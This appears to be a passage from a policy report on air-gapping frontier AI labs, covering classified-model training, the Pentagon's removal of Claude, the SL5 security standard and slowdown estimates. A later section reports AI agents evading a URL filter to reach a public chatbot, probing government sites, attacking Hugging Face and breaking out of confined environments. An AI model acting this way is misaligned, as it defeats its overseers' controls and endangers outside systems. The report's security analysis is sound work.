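A model can memorize parts of its training data and repeat them to someone who asks in the right way. Companies with confidential files also face this problem, but on a classified network it conflicts with the rule that people see only the secrets they need. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, told German that an analyst who works on Iraq should not be reading reports from secret sources on Chinese weapons. If one model were trained on reports about both subjects, the Iraq analyst could ask it for the ones on Chinese weapons, and Raymond said compartmentalization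 would be lost.

Under the executive order on classification, people who restate classified information in a new form must carry over its markings. No public rule appears to explain how this applies to model weights, but the cautious reading is that a trained model takes on the highest classification level and all the compartments of its training data. A model trained on data from ten compartments would then be open only to people with access to all ten, which might be almost nobody. Officials could instead train a separate version for each combination of compartments. Ten compartments allow 1,023 combinations, though only some would match the access that people actually have.

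The usual way around this is retrieval. The system keeps classified documents in a library outside the model, looks up passages that the user is allowed to see, and gives them to the model along with the question. The model's weights never change, so they stay unclassified. Raymond's company prepares documents for such systems, which gives him a reason to stress the danger of training, but the danger is real. Retrieval is better at supplying facts than at teaching skills, however. A model that has to recognize an unfamiliar type of radar image may need to train on thousands of examples, and retrieval can't replace that training.

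Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, described the dilemma to German: "Feed it enough, it knows too much."

A careful official would also never release the weights of a model trained on classified data. Reviewers can test the weights but can't read them, and no test can rule out that some question would draw out a secret. The company still has its original model, but it can't put the improved copy into its products or use it as the starting point for its next model.

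Some knowledge might still get back to the companies. An engineer could learn that a certain setting works better and, if a reviewer agreed that the fact was harmless, tell colleagues outside. According to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), the companies' 2025 prototype contracts with the Pentagon also provide for a two-way exchange that includes data, though it's hard to see how that could extend to classified weights. At a private lab, by contrast, a team can apply what it learns from one version of a model directly to the next.

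The separation creates repeated work for the Pentagon too. An adapter made for one model doesn't fit its successor, so training and testing start again with every new release. If models arrived within Hegseth's 30 days and each stayed in service for six months, their average age in use would be about four months. If adaptation and testing took two more months each time, the average would rise to about six. Users would have to choose between an older model trained on classified data and a newer one without that training.

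### Losing access to Claude

When the Pentagon signed the May agreements, it was also removing Anthropic, the first AI company to work on its classified networks. Anthropic had brought Claude onto those networks through a 2024 deal with Palantir and AWS. In early 2026, the company insisted on contract terms prohibiting mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on the right to any lawful use. The department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign companies, and President Trump set a six-month deadline for phasing out its products.

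In *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, Ma (2026) reports Michael's account of defense leaders realizing how much they depended on Anthropic. The rules for classified software made a quick exit harder because any replacement first had to pass its own security reviews. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* also notes that staff had spent months learning the particular ways Claude fails, knowledge that would be of little use with another model.

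Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that the Marine Corps had decided by March 20 against using Claude in Maven. Other users were slow to give it up, and Federal News Network noted that many in government considered it better than its competitors. On September 10, just over six months after the Pentagon's formal letter to Anthropic, Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He called the transition "great" and said that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT. However, Michael led the transition, and users may have been comparing a new ChatGPT with an older Claude.

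Intelligence work was also interrupted. The National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model in May despite the ban, but parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 in June (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). In late August a federal district judge ruled the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic illegal, but a designation under another law was still before an appeals court when Michael spoke.

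Nobody has published how much work the changeover delayed. Most users seem to have kept Claude until a replacement was ready, so they apparently had to switch tools without a sudden halt like the one at Los Alamos in 2004. The changeover would have been worse if the Pentagon had already trained a version of Claude on classified data. It could have reused the data and tests, but it would have had to start the training over on another company's model.

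Michael's remedy is to use several suppliers. This works well for finished models, which users can swap or compare. It takes more work for models trained on classified data, because the Pentagon would have to adapt, test and guard a separate version for each supplier. Open weights offer a different protection, since a developer can't take back copies it has already delivered. They wouldn't have helped much in this case, though, because the government itself ordered Claude off its networks.

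## The SL5 standard's design for an air-gapped frontier lab

The SL5 standard is a design for a private lab that does nearly all its research inside an air gap, from the first small experiments to the training of a frontier model. The Pentagon's plan, by contrast, would bring only the last stage of training, adapting a finished model, inside an air gap. The standard is probably the most detailed public plan of its kind, and it shows which research tasks such a lab would have to do differently.

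### What Security Level 5 means

RAND (2024) introduced the term SL5 in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report based partly on interviews with 32 security and AI experts. Each of the report's five security levels includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | One of its measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Only the most trivial | Encrypted weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept on servers, never on laptops |
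| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest employees | Access to the weights only through restricted software |
| SL4 | Leading states' standard operations | A hardware limit on how fast data can leave the weight storage |
| SL5 | Most of the leading states' top-priority operations | Weight storage on a completely isolated network |

SL5 also calls for eight independent layers of security and protection equivalent to the government's requirements for Top Secret intelligence. It puts security ahead of keeping systems running. For example, engineers may not plug in an outside device to find a fault on the isolated network, even if something important breaks. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that labs would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

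The experts largely agreed about the lower levels and disagreed about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They argued most about the measures that would most reduce a lab's productivity and collaboration, and their estimates of how large the reduction would be varied widely.

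### The task force and its 43 controls

Lisa Thiergart leads the SL5 Task Force with Phil Reiner, who heads the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology. In her talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) described the task force as a group of about 40 people who wanted US labs to have the option of SL5 within three years. By the following March, its technical track alone had 100 people, and its target was 2028 or 2029.

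Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, among others, but note that this doesn't imply endorsement. These people know how a frontier lab works day to day, which should make the design more practical. Some of their employers would also have to follow the rules, so they had a reason to keep the rules bearable.

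The standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the government's catalog of security controls. It adds settings and guidance for an AI lab to the existing controls. Version 0.1 covers 43 controls in ten families, such as access control, personnel security and supply chain risk. These are only the slow preparations for the planned six-month switch to SL5. The complete version will build on the Pentagon's requirements for Impact Level 6, so the eventual burden will be greater than the 43 controls suggest.

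The main intended user is a lab close to fully automating its own AI research. In such a lab, AI agents write and run most of the experiments, and the best model is useful mainly for improving the next one, with selling access less important. This assumption helps the design because the lab couldn't serve customers from a network with no outside connections. A lab that depends on selling its best model would have to keep a copy somewhere less isolated, and thieves could target that copy instead.

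### From the internet desk to the weights

Anything from outside goes through the staging area to the main SL5 Network, where researchers and agents do most of their work. Further inside, the Weight Enclaves hold the covered models, which are those above a capability threshold the lab chooses.

The outer air gap is there because the lab has secrets besides its weights. RAND explained in a later report that algorithmic insights are much harder to contain, since they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A training trick may fit in a paragraph, so limits on large file transfers would not stop it from leaving.

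Every computer on the network, including the terminals on researchers' desks, must be in a Red Zone, a space built to an adapted version of the SCIF rules. The lab's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits each Red Zone, which avoids the wait for a government accreditor. But Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

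The air gap slows anything that depends on the internet, such as reading a new paper or checking a library's documentation. A building can contain Black Zones, which have no path to the protected information, so a researcher could keep an internet-connected desk down the hall. On each trip, the researcher would pass through a mantrap, a small chamber with interlocking doors. Six ten-minute trips a day would take an hour.

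The remote offices are one of the design's main concessions to ordinary working life. But the design forbids cameras, microphones and video conferencing in Red Zones, so an engineer in San Francisco would have to type to a colleague at the data center instead of sharing a screen and talking through a problem. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose it. The SL5 standard leaves open how to provide backups for devices that shut the link when they fail, and without a backup, one broken device could leave a whole office idle.

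### Code that touches the weights

The ban on untested and unsigned code in the Weight Enclaves mostly affects people who study or change the covered model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model computes its answers, often look at a result, edit one line and look again. The standard doesn't say how long signing should take, so the times in this example are hypothetical. If each round takes five minutes, a researcher can do 96 in an eight-hour day, but only seven if testing and signing add an hour to each.

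Thiergart and colleagues limit the rule's effect by leaving as much work as possible to the confined machines outside the enclaves. Models below the lab's threshold can run there too, so the signing rule should not apply to most of the small experiments that shape a frontier model. Researchers can also debug an analysis on a small model and take only the finished version into the enclave, much as Livermore's programmers use unclassified twins. This works less well for behavior that appears only in the strongest model.

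A high threshold keeps more of a lab's research fast but leaves more of its models in the less protected part of the network.

Signing also covers kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on AI chips. Engineers constantly write new kernels to speed up training. Approving each kernel separately isn't enough, because an attacker could combine several harmless operations to smuggle data out. The chip's firmware could check that operations run in an approved order. Alternatively, engineers could merge many operations into one large "fused" kernel and verify it as a whole. Fused kernels don't require the chip maker's help, but they make programming more complicated, and a researcher who changed the model's structure might need a new one.

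### How fast data may leave an enclave

Grunewald and Brass Gershovich point out in IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that nobody can memorize a terabyte-sized file or pass it on in conversation. The cap on traffic leaving an enclave takes advantage of this. The cap is built into the hardware, so it holds even if thieves control all the software inside the enclave.

The standard gives no number for the cap, so each lab is supposed to choose one based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects. If the weights take up *W* bytes and the cap is *b* bytes per second, copying them out takes at least *W*/*b* seconds. At an illustrative cap of 1 megabyte per second, 2 terabytes of weights would take 2 million seconds, or about 23 days.

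That may not be long enough. IAPS notes that Chinese state hackers have stayed in critical American networks for months or even years before anyone noticed. Thieves might also compress the weights to a quarter of their size, losing some quality, and finish in six days. They would still have to get the file across the outer air gap.

A lower cap would give the defenders more time but also limit the useful work that leaves the enclave. The table assumes four bytes per token of text and 50 tokens a second per AI agent.

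| Cap per second | Time for 2 terabytes to leave | Tokens that can leave per second | Agents it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabytes | 2.3 days | 2.5 million | 50,000 |
| 1 megabyte | 23 days | 250,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 kilobytes | 7.6 months | 25,000 | 500 |
| 10 kilobytes | 6.3 years | 2,500 | 50 |

Text is so compact that a cap of 1 megabyte per second would hardly affect a lab with a few hundred human researchers, but it would constrain an automated lab with tens of thousands of agents. Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to send less text. The lab could release only a model's answer, without its intermediate reasoning. If nine-tenths of the text were reasoning, the same cap would then support ten times as many agents. The strongest model could also send out a short experiment plan and leave a weaker model outside the enclave to write the code.

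Both remedies have drawbacks. A weaker model will make more mistakes. And people often read a model's reasoning to find out why an experiment went wrong, or whether the model is misbehaving, so the tools for reading it would have to be inside the enclave as well.

Interpretability research is harder because it needs the numbers a model computes internally. For example, a model with 100 layers that each produce 10,000 two-byte numbers per token would generate 2 megabytes per token. The record of a million tokens would be as large as the weights and would take another 23 days to send out. The SL5 standard proposes doing such work inside the enclave and sending out only a summary, but then all the code for it needs signing. Interpretability researchers would have to work around both the limit on outgoing data and the signing requirement, and they may well be slowed more than anyone else in the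 lab.

### Training at more than one site

Each enclave is confined to one facility and must not have a direct network connection to another enclave. This departs from current practice. Microsoft, for example, joins data centers with dedicated fiber-optic cables so that several sites can train one model together (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*).

A training update contains roughly one number for every weight, so without compression it is about as large as the model and would also take 23 days to leave the enclave at 1 megabyte per second. In ordinary training, chips exchange updates after every step. If a step takes ten seconds, moving 2 terabytes per step requires 200 gigabytes per second, or 200,000 times the illustrative cap. Even with hundredfold compression, each update would take five and a half hours to transfer under the cap.

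A courier who delivers 2 terabytes on encrypted disks once a day moves an average of 23 megabytes per second. That is 23 times the cap, but daily deliveries can't support exchanges every ten seconds. The two sites would each take 8,640 steps between deliveries and then have to merge models that had diverged.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning with a daily exchange by disk, though they call the idea speculative. It has some logic, because much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating and scoring attempts at tasks, which each site can do by itself with its own copy of the model. But each site would be using weights up to a day old.

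The SL5 standard leaves open whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a leading state, even with several encryption devices in a row. If someone can, the rule might be relaxed. Guo and Tomlinson also treat such links as a threat, because attackers can target them and intercept traffic.

For now, the rule limits the largest training run to the chips at one site. A lab with a data center like Colossus 2 could still train a very large model, but a lab with the same number of chips spread evenly over four sites would have to do most of its training with a quarter of them. The standard doesn't define a facility precisely, but it mentions protected cables between buildings, so a campus might count as a single facility.

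### Vetting, escorts and pairs

A private lab can't grant government clearances, so Thiergart and colleagues propose five Sensitivity Levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. Everyone fills in a private version of the government's long background form, and people with more access have more obligations.

| Level | Vetting and obligations |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Basic checks, a confidentiality agreement and some monitoring; new screening every 18 months at SenL-1 |
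| SenL-3 | Reporting of foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and references; notice of travel |
| SenL-5, for custodians of the weights | Close monitoring; limits on later employment; new screening every 13 months |

New employees can get provisional access during vetting if the lab takes other precautions, so recruits may not sit idle for months. This could make private vetting faster than getting a Top Secret clearance, which takes contractors 243 days on average. In principle, the lab could also admit foreign citizens, but the SL5 standard doesn't yet specify equivalent screening for them.

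The escort rule may cause more trouble. Anyone without SenL-5 who enters a Red Zone needs an escort with SenL-5 to supervise them continuously, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Every terminal on the network is in a Red Zone, so, read literally, the rule requires an escort whenever an ordinary researcher without SenL-5 uses a terminal.

If a lab had 30 custodians, with ten on duty at any time and each able to watch 15 people in an open office, only 150 researchers could use the network at once, and the custodians would do little else. The lab could instead vet all its researchers to SenL-5, but that level is meant for a small group. Some experts RAND interviewed wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. Thiergart and colleagues leave the details of the levels to a separate framework document. A sensible framework would probably separate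 permission to enter an office from permission to handle weights.

Repairs need escorts too. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in large AI data centers fails daily, and sometimes hourly. Six repairs a day at two hours each would take 12 hours of custodians' time.

Sensitive operations on the weights need two people, at least one of them a custodian. The lab decides which operations this rule covers, and the second person can approve a request through software or by supplying half of a cryptographic key. A researcher who wants to copy a model to another enclave at midnight may have to wait until morning. A narrow list of operations and a custodian on every shift would keep most of these waits short.

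It is unclear whether any of this vetting would stop a foreign intelligence service. Private investigators can use only sources that private companies may lawfully consult. Thiergart and colleagues say labs may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers. If labs turned to the government for full clearances, they could again face the usual waits and the citizenship rule. State law is another obstacle, because Illinois and California, where many AI researchers work, restrict how closely employers may monitor their staff.

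### Screening what comes in

The lab must screen any outside material that a model might read, including training data, test questions, code, images and configuration files. This screening looks for hidden attacks as well as ordinary malware, so it delays almost any experiment that needs new outside material.

People can't review much of the material. Suppose the lab brings in the 20 trillion tokens of text that a frontier model might need, in documents of 1,000 tokens each. If the detector wrongly flags one document in a thousand, reviewers will have 20 million to check, which at a minute each is about 167 years of work for one person. Thiergart and colleagues therefore let the lab check only a sample, if it is large enough to show whether the detector works. A sample of 10,000 documents would take one person about a month. They also allow looser thresholds for low-risk data.

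The lab could discard the flagged documents it didn't review, since losing a thousandth of the training text would hardly affect the model. It can't discard a software library that an experiment needs, so a false alarm on one blocks the work until somebody has looked at the file. For engineering velocity, the false alarm rate on code therefore probably matters more than the rate on text, even though text makes up nearly all the volume.

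Screening is also never quite finished. The lab has to record which version of the detector checked each item so that it can rescan old data when a much better version appears. A rescan might find poisoned text in a model's training data after training is over, and the lab would then have to decide whether to retrain the model.

### Chips that may not arrive in time

The standard calls for AI chips that protect the weights even if attackers control the rest of the computer or open up the hardware. The chip has to keep its own keys, prove its identity, block the host computer from accessing its memory, encrypt its traffic with other chips and run only signed code.

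Current chips fall short. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory protection and code checking depend partly on the computer's main processor, and commercial chip makers generally don't promise protection against physical attack. *AI Security Priorities*, a July 2026 research agenda, still treats hardware-enforced protection of model weights as something to develop, and describes defense against the strongest attackers as one of the hardest problems in AI security.

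Designers have to add these features before a chip goes into production, which takes years. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether suitable chips will be available in time, and advise labs to negotiate with chipmakers while a design can still change. Nvidia has a new generation scheduled for 2028. If the features are not in that generation, a lab that wanted full SL5 protection by 2029 might have to accept weaker protection or use specialized chips slower than its rivals'. Slower chips would slow every experiment, including those run outside an enclave.

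The enclaves also need shielded racks, because the electrical signals that chips give off can reveal what they are computing. The required shielding reduces these signals by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion in power. A weaker specification is still under consideration and would presumably make the racks cheaper and easier to maintain.

### Other guidance and the first prototypes

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), published a month before the SL5 standard, compares widely used security standards with the needs of a data center that trains frontier models. It finds that the standards weren't designed for such sites and recommends overlays on SP 800-53, the same approach the task force took.

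Two of the gaps it identifies help explain the SL5 design. The first is that traffic between AI chips may be too heavy for security tools to inspect as it passes, as they do in ordinary offices. A physical cap on data leaving the enclave is attractive because it works without inspection. The second is that existing standards don't do enough to prevent theft of checkpoints, the complete copies of a model that engineers save during training so that they can resume after a failure. At SL5, checkpoints would presumably stay inside the enclave, where a training job could restart from them without using up the outbound allowance.

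NIST, the government's standards agency, is preparing guidance for a much wider range of data centers. Guo and Tomlinson wrote the first public draft, which was open for comment until September 25, 2026. The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, staff and most supply chain questions to other work. It assumes that a data center has outside connections for receiving data and answering customers' requests, and it mentions air gaps and rate-limited gateways only briefly, as options for some sites. A lab could follow this guidance and keep working much as it does today, but its security would fall far short of SL5.

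The two efforts are in contact. At a workshop that NIST (2026) held in July, Thiergart presented the SL5 overlay and a co-author, Luis Cosio, presented "AI705," an adaptation of the SCIF rules for AI data centers. Other speakers presented an SL3 standard from RAND and a framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. SL3 would disrupt a lab's work much less than SL5, and labs may well adopt something like it first.

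RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a more cautious route to SL5, using sites that only run finished models and have fixed software, little connectivity and devices that let data flow in only one direction. It argues that proven technology is good enough to build such a site today, whereas RAND had judged SL5 out of reach two years earlier. Such a site is easier to secure than the lab the SL5 standard tries to protect, where people and agents constantly change the code.

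No lab is known to have built the SL5 design. According to *Guy*, a profile of one of the standard's authors on the website of the AI safety training program MATS, the team is building prototypes of mock SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier labs. These could provide measurements that the standard lacks, such as how long it takes to sign a piece of code or what share of harmless files the screening blocks. The task force doesn't appear to have published any yet.

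## How much isolation would slow frontier AI development

Nobody has published measurements from the SL5 prototypes, so we can only estimate how much an air gap would slow a frontier lab. The slowdown depends on how fast an ordinary private lab works and how often its work needs something from outside.

### The pace at a private lab

OpenAI's releases give a rough idea of the pace of frontier development. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, 113 days after o3. By the end of August 2026, OpenAI had also released versions 5.2, 5.4 and 5.6, averaging a new version at least every 130 days. Version numbers are a crude measure, because one step may be much larger than the next. Still, a lab that lost four months to security work would be about one version behind.

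Most of the computing behind a release goes into experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about $5 billion of computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million, or 10 percent, went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest, which includes trial runs that prepare for a final run, went to experiments, basic research and synthetic data (training material that models generate). The estimate covers one company in one year and depends partly on Epoch's guesses about what each run cost, but it would have to be badly wrong for final runs to be the larger share.

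OpenAI's spending on research computing is also growing. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* projects about $9 billion for 2025, or nearly $25 million a day. Epoch thinks OpenAI could have trained GPT-5 for longer but probably chose not to because of market pressure. If so, avoiding a delay of a few months mattered enough to affect the design of a flagship model.

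Data centers take longer to build than models. The largest typically take under two years, but GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range of just over one year to about 3.6 years for the sites Epoch AI tracks. Epoch dates each milestone to the earliest point it expects a site to reach it, so real construction times may be somewhat longer.

AI does more and more of the programming. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports that in February 2025, insiders said AI had written as much as half of their lab's code, and they expected the share to reach 75 percent by the end of that year. (Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a company that studies the national security risks of AI.) By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading labs.

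### A formula for the slowdown

Let *f* be the share of a work cycle that depends on crossing the gap, and let *k* be the number of times longer that isolation makes this part. The whole cycle then takes

(1 − *f*) + *f* × *k*

times as long as it would at a connected lab. This is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to work out how much a program gains when they speed up one part of it, applied to a part that gets slower.

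Suppose an experiment takes eight hours and 5 percent of that, or 24 minutes, depends on access outside the facility. If isolation makes that part take *k* = 20 times as long, the 24 minutes become eight hours, and the whole experiment takes 0.95 + 1.00 = 1.95 times as long. If better tools reduce *k* to 3, the 24 minutes become 72, and the experiment takes 0.95 + 0.15 = 1.10 times as long.

| Share that depends on the outside | *k* = 3 | *k* = 20 | *k* = 100 |
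|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.02 | 1.19 | 1.99 |
| 5 percent | 1.10 | 1.95 | 5.95 |
| 20 percent | 1.40 | 4.80 | 20.80 |

These inputs are illustrative, since no published study measures *f* or *k* for frontier AI, and the table shows that the answer depends heavily on them. In a year, a lab at 1.10 would do about eleven months of a connected lab's work, while a lab at 1.95 would do about six.

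A task that takes almost no time outside can cause most of the waiting inside, so *f* × *k* is easy to underestimate. A five-minute library install takes up less than 0.1 percent of a four-day cycle. If a daily mirror like Livermore's turns those five minutes into 24 hours, *k* is 288 and the cycle takes 1.25 times as long. Researchers asked how they spend their days would probably never mention the five minutes. A better method would be to count how often they need something from outside and multiply that by the expected wait.

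Like the formula for a project's length, this one ignores useful work that people do while they wait, so it may overstate the loss. But it also assumes that work inside the facility is unaffected, which may understate the loss, because people there can't carry a phone or share a screen with a colleague in another office.

### Adding the start-up delay

The time before the first experiment is a separate matter. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives rough waits for an ordinary lab that wants more computing power:

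| What the lab does | Investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rents chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buys chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Builds a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Builds a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |

Connected labs face these waits too, so only the months that security adds should count as delay from isolation. An expert who works with frontier labs told Harris and Harris that even SL4 measures would take at least a year and a half to two years, and that SL5 would almost certainly need new data centers. The added delay could be fairly short if a lab builds a secure site instead of an ordinary one it was already planning, but a lab that decides after finishing the ordinary site could face another wait of one to three years. In either case, clearances, which take contractors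 about eight months on average, could overlap with construction.

Even a short delay sets a lab back considerably when competitors are building so fast. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Suppose a lab plans a site that would match the record on its opening day. At that rate, if security work delays the opening by six months, the site will open with about 55 percent of the new record capacity.

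### Four kinds of work

Isolation would affect some parts of AI development far more than others. The waits in this table are assumptions.

| Work | Normal cycle | Extra waiting | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 90 days | One day, three times, for a fix from outside | 1.03 times as long |
| Small experiments on a well-stocked network | 1 day | One day in one experiment out of ten | 1.10 times |
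| Small experiments on a poorly stocked network | 1 day | One day in every experiment | 2.00 times |
| Updating a model from users' feedback | 14 days | One day to bring data in, two to get the model out | 1.21 times |
| Training on live websites | Varies | No connection | Not possible without a substitute |

The final training run is the easiest part of development to isolate because the data, code and chips are all in place before it starts. A fault that needs an outside fix could still leave the lab's largest cluster idle. But engineers can prepare for many faults, and the run may be able to continue while they wait for the fix.

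A lab would gain or lose most in its small experiments. Together they use much more computing than the final runs, and each result affects what the researchers try next. The two rows for experiments describe the same people and chips, and differ only in whether the network already holds what the researchers need. A good collection of libraries, papers and datasets is therefore probably worth more to an isolated lab than a faster way of bringing in individual files.

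Learning from users is harder for an isolated lab. A private lab sees which answers people dislike and which tasks the model fails at, and it can train on that. An isolated lab could bring in this feedback in daily batches, but it would then have to move the improved model out before users could benefit, and moving data out is harder than moving it in. A lab that sells nothing, like the one the SL5 design is meant for, doesn't have to release its model, but it can learn only from its own staff and agents.

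The formula doesn't apply to training that needs live websites or tools, because an air-gapped model can't reach them however long the lab waits. The lab has to use a copy of the internet instead, as OpenAI was already doing for some training in September 2026. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes a search task in which an agent was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. On September 20, the agent found a gap in the system that filters requests for website addresses and reached a public chatbot.

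Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported in October that OpenAI had extended the restriction and would no longer allow its frontier models onto the internet during training. So a leading private lab has accepted, at least for now, a limit that might have seemed one of the worst drawbacks of an air gap.

A stored copy of web pages is good enough for practicing searches but less useful for tasks where the website has to respond, such as opening an account, placing an order or dealing with a page that has changed since yesterday. Engineers can build imitation websites for these tasks, but building them and keeping them realistic takes work, and a model may learn habits that work only on the imitations.

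### Private labs are slowing down too

OpenAI's new rule isolates its models but leaves its engineers connected, so a researcher can still download a library in the middle of an experiment. A connected lab under such a rule keeps most of its advantage over an air-gapped one, though precautions like this can slow the lab's work somewhat.

Pauses can also slow development. After the September incident, OpenAI stopped the affected run, and later stopped all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. It resumed training on October 1, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Most projects may have lost less time, because Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) places the decision to halt development just after a disclosure on September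 25, which would make the wider pause about six days.

OpenAI's 11-day halt took away 3 percent of a year's work. It was the company's second halt in three months. The first, in July, followed an attack by its agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. The company said it expected to pause again. Four 11-day halts in a year would take away 12 percent of the year's work, compared with the 9 percent a lab loses when its cycle takes 10 percent longer.

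An isolated lab should therefore be compared with a connected lab that is taking more precautions than it used to. If isolation makes one lab's cycle 1.40 times as long and new safeguards make its rival's 1.15 times as long, the isolated lab's cycle is 1.22 times as long as the rival's.

A physical air gap would have blocked the agent's route to the public chatbot, so an isolated lab might need fewer pauses of this kind, but it would still have some. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that some models broke out of their confined environments when OpenAI told them to try. Agents that did this inside an air-gapped lab could damage its files or reach its protected weights, and managers might have to stop work until they understood what had happened.

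### Annoying but doable

Yonatan Cale worked for about six years as a developer on an air-gapped network in the Israeli military and describes the work as annoying but doable. Cale wants AI labs to protect their methods as well as their weights from foreign states, which probably means moving the engineering onto air-gapped networks. Cale accepts that this will reduce productivity somewhat, but thinks a company such as Anthropic might build a better environment for isolated work than the US government could offer it.

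Cale's main advice to AI labs' chief information security officers is to start early. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO* proposes projects that would hardly affect researchers at first. A lab could install extra network cables and leave them unused. It could record which websites consenting employees visit and find a substitute for each, such as a downloaded copy of Wikipedia. It could also try out a secure way to access model weights, listen to the complaints, and let everyone go back to the old way while it works on a second version.

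The website records could be more valuable than Cale suggests. A lab could use them to measure how often its researchers reach outside its network, which is much of what it needs to estimate *f*. It could get values for *k* from trials of secure tools, and neither step would require disconnecting anything.

A lab that addresses security early can keep allowing people to work from home while it tests alternatives, such as a second secure office closer to where they live. Cale expects that a lab that waits for an emergency will ban working from home outright, because its security staff will have no time to experiment.

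Cale's argument is persuasive about the order in which to do things, but less so about how much isolation would slow development. Cale gives no figures, and "doable" could describe a lab at 1.10 or at 1.95. A military developer also doesn't have a connected competitor releasing a new model every four months.

OpenAI, which has experience training frontier models, is more pessimistic. According to Kitson, the company considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some of its monitoring and testing needs outside connections. This is the strongest objection so far to a full air gap, but it concerns systems built for a connected lab. A lab designed for isolation might be able to run the same monitoring inside. OpenAI also has a business reason to stay connected, since it has customers to serve. Even so, Microsoft needed 18 months to get one finished model running on an isolated cloud,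 and a lab that develops models has many more connections to find and replace.

Several of the security specialists in Harris and Harris were skeptical too. A former operative of Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency, said SL5 would be "really hard" and that even people who understand cybersecurity underestimate the difficulty. Another former operative knew of no ultra-secure project this large that needed so much specialized equipment at short notice. Most of the energy, defense and national security specialists also doubted that the government could run such a project from day to day, because frontier AI moves too fast and requires quick decisions about people and money. That last doubt wouldn't apply in the same way to a private company running its own isolated lab.

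### AI agents inside the gap

A commenter who replied to Cale on LessWrong raised a newer problem, which is that developers lose more by working without AI tools as those tools become more useful. An Anthropic employee behind an air gap couldn't use the coding tool Cursor unless its maker agreed to install it there, and the lab might need similar arrangements for ten other products, each with its own computing needs.

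A frontier lab can replace some of these tools with its own. It also has its newest model inside from the start, unlike the weapons scientists on Venado, who may still be using one from April 2025. But the lab's own tools may not be the best for every job. If the substitutes made all work take 10 percent longer, the slowdown would be the same as in the example with *f* at 5 percent and *k* at 3. A lab with both problems would take about 1.21 times as long.

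Agents can also reduce the need to bring in software from outside. If a library is missing, an agent may be able to write the one function the experiment needs instead of requesting the whole package. Before a project moves to the high side, agents can run it on the low side and list everything it uses. After the move, they can run experiments overnight with what is already there.

Agents shorten the work between crossings, so each wait takes up a larger part of the cycle. Suppose an isolated lab and its connected rival each do four days of work per cycle, and the isolated lab also waits one day for a crossing. If agents cut the work to half a day at both labs, the wait grows from a fifth of the isolated lab's cycle to two-thirds.

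| Who does the work | Connected lab | Isolated lab | Velocity lost to isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with a wait in every cycle | 4 days | 5 days | 20 percent |
| Agents, with a wait in every cycle | 0.5 days | 1.5 days | 67 percent |
| Agents, with a wait in one cycle out of ten | 0.5 days | 0.6 days on average | 17 percent |

In the second row, the isolated lab works more than three times as fast as it did with people but falls much further behind. The loss would stay at 20 percent only if agents that work eight times as fast needed something from outside in just one cycle out of eight. Whether they can work that way has to be tested, and the answer probably differs between tuning a model's settings, where everything needed is already inside, and trying out methods from newly published papers.

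Agents could also overwhelm the people who check what crosses the air gap. If 1,000 agents each asked for one outside file a day and each check took ten minutes, the lab would need about 21 full-time reviewers. With 10,000 agents, it would need more than 200. The lab would have to automate most of the checking, or ration requests and let agents wait.

Human researchers can work around small delays by reading a paper or starting something else, but when agents do the research, those delays become the main limit on speed. Network quality therefore matters more to an automated lab than to a lab of people.

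### Lost speed and stolen work

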